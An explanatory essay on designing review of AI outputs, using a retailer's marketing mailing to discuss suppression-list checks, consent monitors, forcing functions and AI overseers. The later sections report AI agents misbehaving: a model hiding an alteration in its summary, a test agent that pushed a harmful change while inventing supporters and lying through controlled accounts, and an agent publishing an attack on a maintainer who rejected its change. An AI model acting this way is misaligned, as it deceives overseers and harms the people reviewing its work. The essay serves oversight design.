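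Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that the score would create false precision. They answer that organisations must always publish the full profile and that nobody can hide a weak component behind a strong one. A bigger problem here is that the score could be high even if the reviewer is useless. The suggested evidence for verifier strength includes whether each output has a check, and the retailer's mailings had one. The paper also asks for data on how accurate evaluators remain as models improve, which is closer to a catch rate, but an assessor in a hurry could easily settle for evidence that a check exists.

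Kasneci and Kasneci address this more directly. They want organisations to run "explicit tests of reviewing power" to establish whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer to exercise independent judgement. An organisation can check some of this in documents, such as whether the reviewer has access to the suppression list, but protection from the employer is harder to verify that way. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The participants had the power to decide otherwise, and only an experiment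 could show that they didn't use it.

Kasneci and Kasneci would also introduce deliberate faults into realistic workflows to see whether the rest of the organisation notices and recovers when the reviewer misses them. The retailer could let a seeded opt-out's mailing go out to an address it owns, complain from that address, and time how long it takes someone to stop the mailing.

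## Changes to the review and what tests of them show

Suppose the retailer plants errors in its mailings and finds that the employee catches most of the misprints but none of the opt-outs. Before paying for a fix, it needs to know whether she lacked the evidence, didn't look at it, or had too much to read.

### Let software compare the lists

A deterministic check can find the opt-outs that the employee can't see. For the mailing, it could work like this:

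1. Put the addresses in both lists into the same form, for example by removing stray spaces and capital letters. Otherwise "Anna.Lee@example.com" in the mailing may not match "anna.lee@example.com" on the suppression list.
2. Load the current suppression list and find every address that appears on both lists.
3. Refuse to send the mailing if there is even one match.
4. Log the time, the version of the suppression list, the number of addresses compared and any matches.
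5. Tie the employee's approval to this exact list of recipients. The software can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the whole list that changes if anyone adds, removes or alters an address.

If R is the set of recipients and S is the suppression list, the software sends the mailing only if the two have nobody in common:

R ∩ S = ∅

In the Hong Kong simulation, a similar block at the moment of sending stopped every email to an ineligible person.

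If the suppression list fails to load and the software treats it as empty, a check like this finds no matches and lets the mailing go out. The software should therefore block the mailing if it can't load the list, or if the list is much shorter than it was the day before. The retailer can also test the software the same way it tests the employee, by putting an address it owns on both lists.

Even a working check misses people who opted out after its copy of the suppression list was made. If 40 customers unsubscribe on a typical day and the software uses a copy from midnight, a mailing at noon could reach about 20 people who have already opted out. Loading the list just before sending prevents most of these mailings, but it doesn't help customers whose refusal was never added to the list, like those who told the Irish department store in person.

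One customer may also have several addresses. Suppose Anna Lee opted out with her work address, but the retailer still has her personal address from an old order. Comparing customer numbers as well as addresses will find her if somebody has linked the two records. Comparing names would find more people like her, but would also remove strangers who share a name with somebody who opted out. For a newsletter, wrongly removing a customer is usually less harmful than emailing one who opted out.

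The recipients can change after the employee has approved them, too. A mailing tool may store a rule, such as "everyone who bought something in the past year", and apply it again at the time of sending. The employee approves 8,000 people at ten o'clock, and the tool writes to 8,150 at noon. The hash prevents this, because the software recalculates it before sending and stops if the list is different. But a frozen list still includes anyone who unsubscribes at eleven. The retailer can solve both problems by letting the software remove people from the approved list, A, but never add anyone:

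final recipients = A − S at the time of sending

### A monitor that looks for consent

Where the law requires consent, the software also has to find a recorded consent for every recipient.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tests a monitor that applies such a rule to AI agents. The paper's running example is a shop's customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and send marketing emails. The monitor, C-Trace, intercepts each action before it takes effect and checks it against the record of the conversation so far. If the agent tries to send a marketing email and the record contains no consent to marketing, the monitor blocks it. In one example, a customer claims to have consented the day before, but the monitor still blocks the email because it accepts only consent that the shop's own system has recorded.

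C-Trace also enforces rules on what agents may use personal data for, how much of it they may handle, and what they may disclose after someone asks for deletion. Kahani and colleagues tested it on four simulated agents that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They set the agents to comply with whatever the user asked, so any protection had to come from the monitor. In 100 conversations per agent, the user pushed for something that required consent, and the agents broke the consent rule in 50% to 100% of them.

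For comparison, the researchers ran the same conversations through Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data. They also made C-Trace overlook some of the personal data, to imitate a less reliable detector. Converted into the share of consent violations that got through, their results are:

| Agent | Presidio | C-Trace, no data overlooked | C-Trace, 10% overlooked | C-Trace, 50% overlooked |
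|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 98% | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| Airline | 99% | 0% | 7% | 37% |
| Healthcare | 92% | 0% | 10% | 42% |
| Bank | 100% | 0% | 10% | 53% |

Presidio missed nearly everything because, like a proofreader, it examines only what a message contains.

With perfect detection, C-Trace blocks every violation of its rules by design, so the zeros in that column mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The 10% column is more informative. Across all four rules, up to 12% of violations got through at that level. When the researchers made the monitor falsely detect personal data, it raised false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations. Detection is easier in a mailing tool, because the addresses are in a field labelled "recipients" and software doesn't have to find them in free text. The monitor typically added about two millionths of a second per step, so speed isn't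 an obstacle.

The retailer would have to change the published consent rule before using it. As written, the rule permits a marketing email if consent to marketing appears anywhere earlier in the record, regardless of who gave it and whether they have since withdrawn it. This is adequate for a conversation with one customer who has just ticked a box. In a mailing, one customer's consent could cover all 8,000 recipients, and opting out would have no effect. Kahani and colleagues designed the rules to be replaceable, so the flaw is in this rule and not in the approach. But somebody who understands the law still needs to read a deterministic check before the company relies on it.

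### Ask for the reviewer's answer before showing the model's

Some errors take judgement to find, so a person has to look for them. The experiments on trust suggest that people often look less carefully once they have seen the model's answer. A cognitive forcing function is a measure that interrupts this habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from medicine and aviation, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must consider an alternative first.

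Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with few. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source and suggested removing something else.

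In some conditions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In others, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. There was also a condition without AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove:

| Condition | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
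| Suggestion delayed by one of the three devices | 57% | 27% |

With the devices, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions from the AI, down from 64%. People without AI still did far better on the meals where the AI's suggestions were wrong.

Overall accuracy barely changed, so the devices probably lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw a correct suggestion at once, and about 67% when one of the devices delayed it. If these rates held for a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the devices would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This extrapolation is rough, because the difference between 72% and 67% could be due to chance. But it is a reason to reserve such devices for decisions where missing an error is much worse than rejecting good work.

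The result also doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting or asking. Buçinca and colleagues grouped the three devices together in their main comparison and found no significant difference between them. They cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. In the heart-sound trial, however, judging first gave no protection.

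According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The evidence is mostly a correlation between trusting or liking a design more and doing worse on the meals the AI got wrong. Participants found the devices more complex, but their trust in the AI and their wish to use it weren't significantly lower. The abstract also reports that the devices helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others. That was true for completely correct answers, which included the replacement ingredient, but the two groups gained about equally in spotting the ingredient to remove.

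The retailer's employee can't write her own version of 8,000 emails before she reads the model's, but she can write down who should receive the mailing and roughly how many people that is. This takes a minute and gives her something to compare with the model's result. An officer at Meridian Bay who had written "about 14" would have had a good reason to stop when the agent proposed 220. The meal experiment didn't test this kind of prediction.

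### Show the record instead of the model's description

Everyone in that experiment could see the photo of the meal. In 49% of cases, people who saw only the photo found the ingredient the AI had overlooked. People who also saw a wrong suggestion straight away found it in only 8% of cases. Showing reviewers a source next to the model's account of it may therefore help them little. If the source can settle the question, reviewers should see it first or on its own.

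Hiding the model's answer makes reviewers rely on their own skill, which is a drawback when the task is difficult. Without AI, people chose the right ingredient in only 42% of all meals, because most of them were worse at the task than the AI. This is less of a problem when reviewers read a customer record, because understanding "unsubscribed 3 March" takes no special skill.

The approval screen could show a random sample of recipients with each one's last purchase, consent status and its date, and any entry on the suppression list, instead of a sentence from the model such as "these recipients are existing customers". Each status has to appear next to the name it belongs to. Such labels reduced mistakes in Tian and colleagues' experiment on deleting files, but that experiment tested AI agents, not people.

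### Ask questions with checkable answers

A reviewer who has only the model's summary can ask the model what it did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a summary presented an altered run as routine, but the model revealed the alteration when asked specific questions. A model could have answered the same questions falsely, so a reviewer can't treat the answers as proof.

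An admission is more informative than a reassurance. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model changed something without reporting it. Suppose also that a model that did so admits it 60% of the time when asked, and a model that didn't never claims to have done so. If the model denies it, the remaining chance is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%

These numbers are illustrative. The denial makes a problem less likely, but the chance that something is wrong is still about one in 23. If the model sometimes confesses falsely, an admission becomes weaker evidence too.

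Even if an agent answers a question about risk honestly, it may not change what it does next. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a British government test in July 2026 in which a model tried to attack a real software project. When investigators asked the model whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and then continued. A reviewer who asks an agent about a risk therefore also needs the power to stop the agent.

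The most useful questions have answers that the reviewer can check elsewhere. "Did you follow the rules?" invites a yes, but if the employee asks "Which version of the suppression list did you use, and how many matches did you find?", she can compare both answers with the software's log. If the model can't name a version, or its match count differs from the log, she knows what to investigate. She should read the log instead of asking when it already has the answer.

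### Add an AI reviewer

When people have too much to read, an organisation can have another model do some of the reviewing, as the software company in He and colleagues' study did. *Beyond Accuracy* analysed 4,551 judgements by five language models in this role. Each model used excerpts from real reviews to decide whether a restaurant recommendation met a customer's criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and one of the excerpts always showed the failure.

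The researchers varied the process record, which described how an assistant had arrived at the recommendation. Some versions had no record. The most elaborate record listed eight steps, including a claim that the assistant had verified the criterion that the recommendation broke.

With a confident record, the overseers rejected more correct recommendations, though they caught at least 99% of the errors with every version. Without labels on the evidence, the false override rate rose from 39% with no record to 60% with a detailed one. The worst overseer, a Qwen model from Alibaba, went from 58% to 96%. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The overseers' ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms) stayed about the same, but they became stricter.

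About 60% of these wrong rejections included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated this complaint and reduced Qwen's worst rate to 65%. In many of the remaining rejections, the overseer counted a criterion as broken because no review confirmed it. Checking for low confidence wouldn't have filtered out Qwen's mistakes, because its average confidence was about 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it correctly accepted one.

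A strict AI reviewer can create a lot of work for the person who checks its warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the AI reviewer catches all 50 but also rejects 60% of the 950 correct ones. The person then has to check 620 items, of which only about one in 12 contains a real error, and might soon start to dismiss the warnings. A company that adds an AI reviewer should therefore measure how often it rejects correct work before deciding how many of its warnings a person can handle.

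The experiment tested no human reviewers, and because the evidence was always visible, it doesn't show whether AI reviewers would find an opt-out. To check their own scoring, Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to judge conversations in which an agent had committed a violation. Its judgments matched the results of their fixed procedure in all the deletion cases but in only 71% of the consent cases. They attribute the disagreement to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary. The retailer could avoid much of that uncertainty by having a lawyer settle the question once and writing the answer into the software.

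A second reviewer adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the employee and an AI reviewer each catch 60 of 100 errors:

| How their mistakes overlap | Errors that at least one of them catches |
|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 84 |
| Neither can see 20 of the errors, and their mistakes on the rest are independent | 75 |
| They catch the same 60 errors | 60 |

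If the AI reviewer catches errors independently of the employee, it catches 24 of the 40 that the employee misses. If both catch the same errors, the AI reviewer adds nothing, even though its catch rate is still 60%. An AI reviewer that receives only the text of the emails can't see the opt-outs either, and it may share misconceptions with the model that wrote the emails.

The order of review can also create shared errors. If the employee sees the AI reviewer's verdict first, she may adopt its mistakes, and two approvals are then little more evidence than one. The retailer can reduce this risk by recording the two verdicts separately and sending disagreements to someone with access to the underlying records.

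### A harmful change that people stopped

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the July 2026 test that led to the attack on a software project. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. One agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the maintainer refused and investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

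After a student from outside the project posted a warning about the change, two accounts controlled by the agent insisted that the change was harmless and gave detailed reasons, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story. The student began to wonder whether he had accused somebody unfairly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks pointed to the same conclusion, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

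The maintainer had much of what the retailer's employee lacked. The proposed code was public and contained the evidence, and somebody had pointed out the problem. The change could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, so the maintainer had time to consider the warning and the replies. In the detection model, v was 1, and the warning made the maintainer more likely to look in the right place and recognise the danger.

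It is unclear whether the maintainer would have noticed the problem alone. The approval step kept the change out while people argued about it, but much of the credit for finding the error belongs to the student. A company that reviews its mailings in private has no strangers following the review, so it would need to give a second person access to the evidence and a simple way to object.

The student's use of Claude is a small example of a person working with an AI critic. The agent ran on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, so in this case two models from the same developer didn't share a blind spot. But the student had also run the code himself, so it's hard to know how much Claude's opinion contributed. Running the code gave better evidence because it didn't depend on anyone's description.

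This single success doesn't show how often reviewers catch such problems. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Reviewers can also face retaliation for rejecting a change. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, describes rejecting a change proposed by an AI agent, which responded by publishing an article that attacked his character.

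Matplotlib had already introduced a policy to deal with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. It requires any new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. If contributors follow the policy, it works like a limit on the number of changes to review, because some bad ones never reach the maintainers. It also gives the first check to somebody who knows what the change is meant to do.

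### The mailing review, redesigned

The retailer can now use software for the comparisons and leave the employee to handle questions that can't be answered from a list.

| Question | Who answers it | What the retailer records |
|---|---|---|
| Has any recipient opted out? | Software | Time, version of the suppression list, number compared, matches |
| Does every recipient have the permission the law requires? | Software, which excludes unclear records | The rule applied and the number excluded |
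| Do the discount and loyalty points match the company's records? | Software | Mismatches and corrections |
| Is this the right message for these people today? | The employee | Her expected audience, what she opened, her decision and her reasons |
| Is the approved mailing the one going out? | Software | Hashes of the text and recipient list, and any addresses removed since approval |

The employee starts by writing down who should receive the mailing and about how many people she expects. She then sees the actual number, the rule that selected them, and the records of a dozen random recipients. She reads a few complete messages and any that the software flagged. From the sample, she may find that the rule is wrong, for instance because it includes people who were buying gifts. She also decides whether the offer is suitable at all, which it may not be for customers in a town that flooded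 yesterday.

She can reject a mailing that passed every software check, but she can't approve one that failed the opt-out check. If she thinks an entry on the suppression list is a mistake, she asks a colleague responsible for customer records to check it. If she could make exceptions herself, the sales manager would have a reason to press her for one whenever the number of recipients was disappointing.

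When the software finds opt-outs before approval, it blocks the mailing and shows her the number instead of silently deleting the matches. 300 matches suggest that the model didn't apply the opt-out rule and may not have applied other rules, so she sends the selection back for correction. After approval, the software can remove the few people who have unsubscribed in the meantime, because that doesn't point to a fault in the selection.

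The retailer also has to protect the reviewer's time, so it caps the number of mailings she reviews in a day and lets the others wait. Seeded errors test both the software and her reviewing. If customers complain while a mailing is going out, she can stop the remaining messages without asking the sales manager.

On the day of the spring sale, the software finds 300 opt-outs among the 8,000 recipients and blocks the mailing. The employee returns it, and the corrected list contains 7,700 people, close to the number she had written down. She approves it at ten o'clock. Two customers unsubscribe before noon, so 7,698 messages go out. One reaches a man who told a shop assistant last week that he wanted no more newsletters, but the shop assistant had no way to record this in the system. When he complains, the employee adds him to the suppression list and asks for a form that shop staff can use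 to record such requests.
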